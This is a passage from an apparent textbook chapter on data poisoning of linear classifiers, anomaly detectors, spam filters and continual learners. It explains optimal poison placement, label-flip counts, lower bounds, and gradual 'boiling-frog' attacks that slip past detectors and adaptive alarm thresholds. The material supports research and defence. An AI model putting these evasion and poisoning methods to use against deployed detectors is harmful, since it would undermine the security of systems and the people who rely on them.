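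In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) question whether poisoning linear classifiers requires such complex methods. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, produces the tight clusters mentioned in the discussion of the nearest-mean classifier. It places mislabelled points where the opposing class is densest, without training a classifier. To simplify the search, it builds each poison image as a weighted sum of randomly chosen images from that class. With 15 such images, the attacker chooses 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values.

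Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with gradient attacks that solve the nested problem. They tested support vector machines and logistic regression on pairs of digits and of photographed objects. The heuristic lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and by more in some cases with weak regularisation. It was also much faster. With a support vector machine at C = 1, it generated 100 poison images for the digits 4 and 0 in 11 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the gradient attack. With logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it generated 75 poison images in 9 seconds, compared with 4.7 hours.

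These results show that the heuristic can match a gradient search, but that search may have stopped at a poor local optimum, so the heuristic could still fall well short of the best possible attack. The timed digit attacks also used 100 poison images for 400 clean ones, a rate of 25%. As the nearest-mean example showed, poison on the opposing mean moves the boundary less per point than distant poison, so the heuristic should compare less well when the attacker can add only a few points. Limits on pixel values probably help the heuristic, because they rule out the distant positions that an optimiser would otherwise use.

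### Substitute data and substitute models

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can optimise the poison against a different one. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on Spambase and on a collection of ransomware and harmless programs, with an attacker who knew the training data but not the learning algorithm. Poison designed for one linear classifier did very similar damage to another, and less but still noticeable damage to a small neural network. Poison designed for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

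Poisoning attacks should transfer between linear classifiers, because a poison point pulls w along y·x under all the usual losses and only the strength of the pull differs. A network's response also depends on the features it learns. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied a wide range of linear and non-linear classifiers and found that transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the attacked classifier is and how complex the substitute is.

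If the training data are unknown, the attacker can estimate the clean gradients from similar data. The random error in the average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of similar points. However, H⁻¹ magnifies the remaining error in directions where the clean data vary little, so the trained classifier's parameters can still be far from those the attacker wants. Beta Poisoning needs only an estimate of where one class is dense. Cinà and colleagues made this estimate from a separate sample of images, without access to the training set, and their attack matched gradient attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier and its data.

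## How many points a misclassification takes

A successful attack with 40 poison points shows that 40 are enough, but not that fewer would fail. Finding the smallest sufficient number takes an exhaustive search or a proof, and that number depends on the attacker's goal. Moving the boundary past one target point can take only a few poison points even when raising the overall error rate takes many.

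### The fewest label flips for one target

Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip labels and knows that the classifier is linear but not how the victim trains it. For a given target and desired class, they define robustness r as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and assigns the target to the desired class.

Equivalently, r is the smallest number of clean training points that a hyperplane can misclassify while keeping the target on the wanted side. If a hyperplane keeps the target on that side, flipping the labels of the clean points it misclassifies makes it fit every label. Conversely, if a hyperplane fits every label after some flips, the flipped points are exactly the ones it misclassifies in the clean data.

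In the earlier support vector machine example, the negatives were at −3, −2 and −1 and the positives at 1, 2 and 3. Suppose an attacker wants an input at 2.6 classified as negative. A boundary at 2.8 does this and misclassifies only the points at 1 and 2. No other boundary that puts 2.6 on the negative side misclassifies fewer, so r = 2. For an input at 0.5, r = 0, because a boundary at 0.8 fits all six labels.

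But r depends on which classifiers exist, not on which one training produces. After the attacker relabels 1 and 2 as negative, the maximum-margin rule puts the boundary at 2.5, so the input at 2.6 is still classified as positive. An input at 2.4 also has r = 2, and the same two flips do cause it to be misclassified. The input at 0.5 needs no flips by this definition, yet a support vector machine trained on the clean data classifies it correctly.

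### Why the exact number is hard to compute

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, and so NP-hard like the nested problems discussed earlier. They prove this by translating vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the problem is to decide whether a small one exists.

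A graph with n vertices becomes a training set with n + 1 features. Each vertex becomes a negative-labelled point with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Each edge becomes a positive-labelled point with 1s in the positions of its two vertices and in the last position, and zeros elsewhere. The target has a 1 only in the last position, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. For a triangle, the vertex points are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the edge points are (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1), and the target is (0, 0, 0, 1).

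Suppose first that b = 0. The target is negative only if the last weight is negative. An edge point can then stay positive only if at least one of its vertices has a positive weight. That vertex's own point has a positive score, so the attacker has to flip its label. The flipped vertices therefore cover every edge. Flipping an edge point instead doesn't reduce the number of flips, because flipping one of its vertices would have the same effect. So r equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for the triangle.

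The printed proof allows any bias but does not account for it at this step. A classifier with w = (1, 1, 1, 9) and b = −10 labels all six points of the triangle correctly and gives the target a score of −1, so the attacker needs no flips. The proof can be fixed by adding to the training set more positive-labelled points at the origin than the graph has vertices, because a negative b would then require too many flips.

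### Bounds on 15 data sets

For small training sets, an integer program can find r exactly, with one yes-or-no variable per training point. To get a lower bound for larger sets, Gupta and colleagues split the data at random into parts, solve each part and add up the results. The sum can't exceed r, because the best hyperplane for the whole set makes at least as many errors in each part as that part's own best hyperplane. However, with d features, a hyperplane can usually produce any labelling of d + 1 points, so a part with fewer points than features typically adds nothing to the bound.

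Any hyperplane with the target on the wanted side gives an upper bound. To find a good one, Gupta and colleagues add copies of the target with the wanted label, using one more copy than there are training points. They then train a classifier and count the clean points it gets wrong. They do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest count. Then they flip the labels of the points misclassified in that run, retrain without the copies and check whether the target gets the wanted class. The table shows averages over the test points for six of the 15 data sets.

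| Data set | Training points | Upper bound | Share of training points | Lower bound | Wanted class after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 0.03 | 17% |
| Letters, D and O | 1,335 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 0.68 | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 87 | 33% |
| Photographs of pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 0.01 | 98% |
| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 0.96 | 99% |
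| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 111 | 93% |

The average upper bound ranges from about 1% to almost 32% of the training points, with the digits and the loans at the two extremes. The average lower bound is below one point on 11 of the 15 data sets, which leaves a wide gap between the bounds. The lower bound can be more informative for individual targets. On the census data, it is zero for the median test point but above 500 for 5% of test points.

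Flipping the labels of two training images from 0 to 4 makes it possible for a linear classifier to label a particular handwritten 0 as a 4. Other digits in the same data set took one flip. However, the flips produced the wanted class in only 17% of cases on this data set, the lowest rate of any. On the five data sets where the upper bound averaged less than 5% of the training points, the success rate was between 17% and 55%. After so few flips, many classifiers fit the data almost equally well, and training often produces one that still gives the target its original class. On the census data, adding random flips lowered the classifier's accuracy without making the wanted class more likely.

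A high upper bound doesn't mean that a target is safe either. When the classes overlap, r includes all the errors that the best linear classifier would make without any attack. On the film reviews, Gupta and colleagues also ran the influence-based relabelling search described earlier. It found sets averaging 67 flips, and retraining produced the wanted class in 61% of cases. They treat the 67 and their own 1,758 as upper bounds on the same quantity, but the relabelling search is only meant to change one prediction and doesn't require the retrained classifier to fit every other label.

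### The same poisoning rate, very different damage

An indiscriminate attacker has no single point to get misclassified, so studies usually fix the poisoning rate and measure the rise in error. Suya and colleagues (2023) ran four optimised attacks against undefended linear support vector machines at a poisoning rate of 3%. The table gives the result of the best attack on each data set, with two ratios that help explain why the results differ.

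| Data set | Clean error | Rise in error, points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

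On any one data set, the four attacks mostly did similar damage. The clean error is a poor predictor of how much damage the attacks do. Adult has by far the highest clean error, but the attacks added little to it. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary, which almost eliminated the clean error but left the classifier just as vulnerable.

The Dogfish figure needs care because the paper's text puts the rise at about 9 points, close to the total error after poisoning, 8.7%. The attacks could also use the test images to design the poison, and on this small data set the poison overfitted to them. The poisoned classifier misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images, so Suya and colleagues took both into account. A poisoning rate of 0.1%, about two images, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%, so on the test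 images alone Dogfish would look almost as vulnerable as Enron.

### The best attack on two Gaussian classes

Similar results from four attacks might mean that a data set is hard to poison, or that all four attacks are weak. There is some evidence that the attacks are weak. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal attack does at least as much damage when it is allowed more poison, but several of the attacks did less damage on Enron as the poisoning rate rose.

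They therefore worked out the optimal attack for a simple case with one feature, two equally common Gaussian classes of equal spread, and hinge loss. The weight w can only be 1 or −1, and the poison must lie between −u and u. In typical cases, an optimal attacker places all the poison at the two ends, with negative labels at u and positive labels at −u.

Suppose the class means are −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the clean error is 2.28%. As long as w stays at 1, the poison can only shift the boundary, which stops where the pull of the clean points that violate the margin balances the pull of the poison. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the boundary moves 0.12 units and the error rises to only 2.36%. Moving the poison further out doesn't shift the boundary more, because the hinge gradient in b is the same at every distance.

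Reversing the weight does much more harm, raising the error to 97.7%. Training reverses it if that lowers the total loss. The average clean loss rises from 0.083 to 3.000, while the loss of each poison point falls from 1 + u to zero. The attacker therefore needs 0.03 × (1 + u) to exceed the 2.917 increase in clean loss, so u must be more than 96. If the class means are −1 and 1, a u of 53 is enough. A real support vector machine can also shrink its weight gradually, which helps the attacker. With the original class means and half the poison at each end, w would reach zero at u ≈ 67 and reverse beyond that.

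### Separation, spread and room for poison

To extend the Gaussian analysis to many features, Suya and colleagues measure three quantities along the clean classifier's weight vector w. Separation is the difference between the two class averages of w·x, spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, and room is the difference between the largest and smallest values of w·x that permitted poison points can take. Only the ratios in the table matter, since multiplying w by a constant scales all three quantities by the same factor.

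For general data there is no exact formula, but the min-max bound of Steinhardt and colleagues still applies. Evaluated at the clean classifier, it gives:

error after the best attack ≤ average clean loss + poisoning rate × largest loss of a permitted poison point

Good separation and low spread reduce the first term, and less room for poison reduces the second. But the bound is loose. Even when Suya and colleagues use a better classifier than the clean one for the right-hand side, the bound is 20.1% for MNIST 1 and 7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%.

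Of the three factors, room has the strongest evidence that it causes the differences. Pixel values in MNIST 1 and 7 run from 0 to 1. Allowing poison images with values up to 10 increased the damage from 2.4 to 15.6 points, while the clean data and the clean classifier stayed the same. In another test, Suya and colleagues replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it. The ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the damage rose to 8.1 points, but the ratio of separation to room also fell, so this test doesn't isolate one factor.

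The ratios also depend on which test points are included. Suya and colleagues use only those that the clean classifier gets right, which they argue is the right choice for predicting new errors. On all test points, Adult's ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, which would wrongly suggest that Adult is easy to poison.

Better features can improve all the ratios at once. Suya and colleagues tested a linear classifier of trucks and ships on features from networks trained on ten kinds of image. Deeper, longer-trained networks gave higher ratios and less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. When they removed trucks and ships from the networks' training data, a more realistic setup, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for spread and −0.90 for room.

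### Random label flips

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of random poisoning, whereas the attacks above place their points carefully. They took 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing photographs. Both datasets have ten classes. They then gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label. The models were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives their accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

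| Data and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

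Flipping 1,600 labels lowered the linear models' accuracy by 5 to 7 points and hardly affected the random forest. The flips were spread over nine wrong classes, so even when 20% of labels are flipped, each wrong label appears on only about 2% of a class's images. The forest can therefore stay accurate because it decides by local votes, whereas in a linear model every flipped label affects the same set of weights. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so the forest's small changes and the support vector machine's slight recovery on Fashion-MNIST may be chance.

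The forest doesn't stay stable when an attacker chooses the points. In the same study, Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The forest then assigned to class 0 all MNIST test images with the square and 99% of those from Fashion-MNIST.

### A limit for every learner

So far the counts apply to particular classifiers. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that some poisoning rates defeat any learner. Their limit belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, reach an error of at most ε for every possible distribution of the data. In the malicious noise model, an attacker takes control of each training example with probability η and can then change both its features and its label. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates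 the theorem, no learner can tolerate

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

The proof constructs two situations that call for different classifiers but produce the same training data. Suppose there are only two kinds of input, A and B, and B makes up 5% of the clean data. The class of A is given, but the learner has to infer the class of B from the data. Among 1,000 clean points, about 50 are of kind B, and the attacker adds another 50 with the opposite label. The training data then contains about 50 positive and 50 negative points at B, whichever label is correct. If the learner picks one label for B, it will misclassify 5% of all inputs in the situation where the other label is correct.

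The attacker controls 50 of 1,050 points, or 4.8%, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.05. If we divide by the 1,000 clean points instead, the limit is ε, so at a poisoning rate of 5%, no learner can guarantee an error below 5%. Collecting more data doesn't help if the number of poisoned points grows in proportion. The abstract of *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any number of examples and any nontrivial set of classifiers.

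A learner can do better only by choosing at random. If it labels each input of kind B by a coin toss, its expected error is 2.5% in both situations. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error comes arbitrarily close to half the deterministic limit in general, and states that no learner can do better than half.

A learner that doesn't randomise can come close to the original limit by choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors, provided that some available classifier fits the clean data perfectly. With k poison points, that perfect classifier makes at most k errors, so the chosen one also makes at most k and misclassifies at most k clean points, wherever the poison lies. At a poisoning rate of 3%, k is 3% of the number of clean training points. The rise of 33 points on Filtered Enron therefore seems to come largely from minimising the hinge loss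 instead of the number of errors. But finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is essentially the same hard search as computing r.

Efficient learners have weaker guarantees. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li also showed how to convert any efficient learner into one that tolerates a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. If the original learner needs fewer examples, the converted one can tolerate a higher noise rate.

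### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that, for a single target and a training set of N points, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned points. Here n is the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the target correctly with some fixed probability. If N is 50,000 and n is 500, the limit is on the order of 100 points. If a better learner needs only 50 samples, the limit rises to the order of 1,000.

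Suppose that two possible data distributions differ in a fraction δ of their probability, and that the correct prediction for the target depends on which one is real. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean samples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by poisoning about δN points. Similarly, in the example of A and B, if 5% of inputs are of kind B, a learner needs around 20 clean points to expect to see one, and the attacker has to poison about one point in 20.

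They prove the conjectured relationship in three cases:

| Task | Clean samples needed | Poison that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| k clearly separated groups that only need the right names | order of k | order of N/k |
| m unrelated inputs that the learner has to memorise | order of m | order of N/m |
| k round Gaussian classes | order of k/Δ | order of NΔ/k |

In the last row, Δ is small when the target is almost equally far from the centres of the two nearest classes. A classifier needs many clean samples to learn to classify such a target correctly, and an attacker can change its predicted class with few poison points. As with the nearest-mean classifier, the number of poison points needed grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

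The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove points as well as add them. The theory also has to exclude learners that ignore the training labels and always give the right answer by luck, because no amount of poison would affect them. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result that an attacker can succeed with far fewer points if training on clean data already has a reasonable chance of producing the mistake. In that case, the attacker can cause it by replacing roughly √N of the N training points, which is 0.1% when N is one million.

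Suya and colleagues point out that n is usually unknown and that the hidden constant can matter a great deal, so the conjecture rarely gives an actual number of points. It also doesn't account for the size of the region where poison points are allowed. Allowing pixel values up to 10 increased the damage on MNIST 1 and 7 more than sixfold without changing the clean data or n. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns the best possible defence, because a defender could reject impossible pixel values. But it means N/n can't predict how an undefended linear classifier will behave.

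Suya and colleagues also warn against adding up the limits for single targets to predict an indiscriminate attack. The conjecture allows a different set of poison points for each target, but an indiscriminate attacker must use one set for all of them. Points that move the boundary past one input can move it away from another.

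## Slow poisoning of a model that keeps learning

The attackers in the previous sections poison a training set once, and the victim trains on it once. Many spam filters and intrusion detectors instead retrain regularly on the data they receive, because spam and network traffic change. To guard against poisoning, such a system may train only on inputs that its current model accepts as normal. But every update moves the boundary of what the model accepts, so an attacker can gradually move it a long way using inputs that the current model accepts at each step. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

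### A sphere that follows its data

Kloft and Laskov analyse an anomaly detector that learns only what normal data look like. It averages their feature vectors to get a centre c, accepts any input within a fixed radius r of c and raises an alarm for everything else. The decision boundary is therefore a sphere. Each accepted input joins the training data and moves the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input A that lies outside the sphere. They can send new inputs but can't change or delete stored ones, and they know where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic because someone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same centre.

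Suppose a detector on a line accepts any input within 1 of its centre, which starts at 0, and each accepted input moves the centre a tenth of the way towards that input. An attacker wants to get an input at 1.45 accepted, which the detector would initially reject. The attacker first sends a point at 1, which moves the centre to 0.1, then points at 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The detector accepts all five, which moves its centre to 0.5, so it now accepts inputs up to 1.5, including the one at 1.45.

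The attacker's best poison point lies on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of A. To see why, let a be the vector of length 1 that points from the centre c towards A, and write the poison point as c + b, where b can't be longer than r. If an accepted input has weight 1/n, the new centre is c + b/n, and its progress towards A is (b·a)/n. The product b·a is the length of b times the cosine of the angle between b and a, so its maximum is r, reached only when b = ra. The best point therefore moves the centre by r/n, while a point on the edge but 60 degrees off makes half as much progress. The largest possible step is the same wherever the centre is, so taking the best step each time is also the best overall plan.

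### What the detector remembers

Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii. If A is four radii from the original centre, the attacker needs D = 3. The number of points this takes depends on how the detector treats old data.

If every new point has the same weight 1/n, each attack point adds 1/n, and after i of them

D = i/n

If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything, the weights shrink as data accumulate:

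D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(exp(D) − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement. Nelson and Joseph established this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave another proof before turning to detectors with limited memory. The table shows the approximate number of attack points for n = 1,000.

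| Displacement in radii | Fixed weight 1/n | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,400 |

A long memory protects well against inputs far outside the sphere but hardly at all against inputs just beyond its edge.

Keeping every point also makes the detector slow to follow genuine change. Suppose a detector has stored 100,000 points when ordinary traffic shifts slightly, and it accepts all the new traffic. If it keeps every point, the next 1,000 points move its centre by only 1% of the shift. If each new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the same 1,000 points move the centre by 63%. The detector that keeps every point needs about 172,000 new points to move that far, and its sphere is in the wrong place until then.

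A detector that stores exactly n points must drop one whenever it adds one. If it drops a random point, the expected displacement is again i/n. The attacker does better if the detector drops the oldest point, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent. This is because the first points to drop out are clean ones near the original centre, which the current centre has already moved away from. If the detector on the line stores ten clean points at 0, ten attack points move its centre by 1.59 radii under this rule, compared with an expected 1 under random dropping.

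In simulations by Kloft and Laskov, the displacement still grew linearly when the detector dropped the stored point nearest to the new one, even though a new attack point should then tend to replace an earlier one. The simulations used 100 stored points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. In few dimensions, the displacement was comparable to that of a detector that keeps everything, but in many dimensions it grew faster than with a fixed weight. The attacker gains most by placing each new point as far towards A as possible while the stored point it should replace is still the nearest. There is much more room to do this in high dimensions. If 100 equal balls filled the sphere, one around each stored point, their radius would be about a tenth of the sphere's in two dimensions but 95% of it in 100 dimensions.

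### An attacker with a share of the traffic

So far only the attacker has been sending data. Normally, ordinary traffic arrives as well and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of all incoming points, and suppose that each point has weight 1/n. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, and an ordinary point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

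ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053 radii, and one with 50% by one radius. The shift of three radii, which took 3,000 or 19,100 points without ordinary traffic, now requires the attacker to control 75% of the traffic.

The weight affects only how fast the displacement approaches its limit. With n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the expected displacement reaches half its limit after about 730 incoming points, of which the attacker sends around 36. If the detector keeps all its data, the forces balance at the same limit, but reaching half of it takes about 1,070 points.

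Kloft and Laskov's proof for the fixed weight assumes that ordinary points are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, centred on the original centre and always within r of it. This assumption is awkward because the detector learns online to keep up with changing traffic. The result also describes the expected displacement, so a single run can exceed it, although the variance approaches zero as n and the number of incoming points grow.

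The proof also assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point, even after the sphere has moved. In practice, some ordinary points fall outside the shifted sphere, where they set off false alarms and no longer pull the centre back. If the detector rejects half of all ordinary points, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic supplies 9.5% of the points that the detector learns from. This larger share makes the next shift easier, which can lead the detector to reject more ordinary points and increase the attacker's share again.

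To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov put a limit α on the share of ordinary inputs that cause false alarms. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe centre and stops learning. For ordinary data distributed symmetrically around the centre, the expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 of the simpler model.

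### Exploits in web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks of 20 types, generated with the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, so the feature space had 256³, or about 16.8 million, dimensions.

Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control of the incoming data, against a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the nearest one at each update. The attacker had to send at most about 88 points, or 35% of the number of stored requests, to get an exploit accepted. The attack progressed linearly, as in the simulations, but about half as fast as it would with a fixed weight. Kloft and Laskov calculated these points in a simplified feature space with 256 dimensions, so a real attacker would still have to turn them into requests. They suggest joining pieces of ordinary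 requests and putting them in a part of the message that web servers are supposed to ignore, though the resulting requests could be conspicuously long.

With 1,000 training requests, the typical exploit of each type lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere. At these distances, keeping all data would make little difference (see the first row of the table above). The formula ν = D/(1 + D) shows that the attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, which the paper's text loosely rounds to 5–20%. In a simulated attack with one of the harder exploits, for which the formula gives 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

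On a site with 1,000 ordinary requests a day, an attacker needs to send about 180 requests a day to make up 15% of the traffic, but on a very busy site reaching that share could be impractical. The detector started with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and Kloft and Laskov judged 0.5% a reasonable limit to avoid disturbing its operator unnecessarily. They also suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. Limiting the false-alarm rate keeps the displacement close to the value given by the formula, but it doesn't stop an attacker with a large enough share of the traffic.

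### Spam filters that update themselves

In the blacklisted-address attack that Miller and colleagues describe, the filter labels mail as spam because of its sender. The attacker can therefore place poison in the middle of the legitimate mail starting with the first message, without having to stay within a sphere or advance in steps.

When a nearest-mean filter has a legitimate-mail mean of −2 and a spam mean of 2, its boundary is at 0. If a quarter of all mail labelled as spam is poison at −2, the spam mean settles at 1 and the boundary at −0.5. The filter blocks a legitimate email at −1 only if more than half of the mail labelled as spam is poison. Here, too, the effect levels off at a value that depends on the attacker's share. Unlike the best poison against the anomaly detector, which moves outward with the centre, this poison stays at −2.

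When a filter scores words individually, some words' scores are easier to poison than others. Huang, Joseph and colleagues explain this for the spam filter SpamBayes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). A rare word's score depends on few emails, so it changes quickly, but the word is also less likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants blocked. Suppose a word has appeared in two legitimate emails and no spam. After ten attack messages containing it, 83% of the emails with that word are labeled spam. If the word had appeared in 200 legitimate emails instead, the figure would be 5%. A spammer may want legitimate mail blocked so that users turn off the filter, and a dishonest business may want to block orders sent to a competitor.

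A filter that trains on its own decisions is also open to the stepwise attack. In the nearest-mean example, the filter labels a message just on the legitimate side of the boundary as legitimate, which pulls that class's mean towards the boundary and moves the boundary itself. The attacker then sends another message just inside the new boundary. If each message has weight 1/1,000, it takes about 1,390 messages to move the boundary from 0 to 1, and the filter classifies every one as legitimate when it arrives.

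### Boiling the frog on a backbone network

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned a detector for floods of malicious traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic volumes on a network's links lie close to a subspace spanned by four such directions, and the detector raises an alarm when the part of the traffic outside that subspace is too large.

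The attacker tries to turn the subspace towards the links that the flood will use. Suppose two links have independent traffic with variances 4 and 1, and the detector keeps only the direction of greatest variance. That direction belongs to the first link, so a flood on the second lies entirely outside the subspace. The attacker can add irregular traffic to the second link, which doesn't have to resemble the flood, until that link's variance exceeds 4. The detector then keeps the second link's direction instead and misses the flood.

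Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 access points, measured every five minutes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. The more effective of their two methods adds the most traffic when the volume is already high. Raising traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% in the week before the flood doubled the miss rate, and raising it by 10% brought the miss rate to 24%. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

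Huang and colleagues compare poison that grows by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the miss rate rises considerably within a few weeks. Slower growth takes many weeks to do the same but is harder to notice. In *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the same group developed a defence for this type of detector.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) present autoencoders in industrial control systems as detectors that learn online but are harder to poison. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, so a large reproduction error can indicate an anomaly.

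### Continual learning

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of data sets, called tasks, usually without access to the earlier ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study methods that fit each new task but penalise large departures from the previous parameters. In their simplest case, the model is a single number w and each task supplies one observation y:

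new w = c × old w + (1 − c) × y

The penalty determines c, which lies between 0 and 1. If c is constant, this is the anomaly detector's update with fixed weight 1 − c.

If an attacker adds the same amount Δ to every observation, the error in w approaches Δ. With a true value of 5, a starting value of 0, c = 0.9 and Δ = 1, w is 5.97 after 50 tasks. Hu and Duan prove that varying the penalty over time can't solve this problem, because a learner that eventually forgets its wrong starting value also learns Δ, while one that resists Δ keeps part of its initial error. Noise with zero mean does less lasting harm because averaging over T tasks removes it, unless its variance grows at least in proportion to T.

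The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls models that keep learning more resistant to traditional poisoning, but Hu and Duan call them highly vulnerable. The example suggests that both can be right. If the attacker adds Δ = 1 to a single observation, w moves by 0.1, and another 20 updates on clean tasks reduce this shift to 0.012. But repeated poisoning leaves a permanent error, and a single poisoned task can do severe temporary damage if Δ is large.

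A poisoned task also gets around defences that look for a few bad points among many good ones. If an attacker supplies one task out of 100, they control 1% of all the data but 100% of the data in that training step. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) concludes that most standard defences don't suit continual learning because they assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned.

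Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, into 100 tasks and poisoned ten chosen at random. They trained only a linear layer on top of a pretrained image network. The model learned more slowly during the attack, but test accuracy looked stable and did not reveal the poisoning. Their detection score, which compares the last two parameter updates after removing the influence of earlier tasks, peaked at every attack. When the score was too high, the system discarded both updates, which kept accuracy close to the level without an attack.

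These were sudden attacks, the easiest kind for such a score to catch. The practical version of the method compares each score with the average of recent scores, so a patient attacker could raise that average gradually. Suppose the alarm threshold is twice the average of the last ten scores. A score that grows by 5% per task stays at about 1.3 times that average, so it never triggers the alarm, even though it grows more than elevenfold over 50 tasks. Hu and Duan also derive a threshold that doesn't depend on recent scores, but their guarantee covers only a fixed number of poisoned tasks.

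Hu and Duan also tested iCaRL, a method that stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. It withstood the ten poisoned tasks better than a method that only penalises parameter changes, because the stored examples were clean. It did significantly worse under frequent poisoning with carefully directed noise. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, they trained a whole network from scratch instead of a linear layer. Accuracy was less stable under attack than on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the lack of pretrained features.

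## Deep networks, where training also changes the feature space

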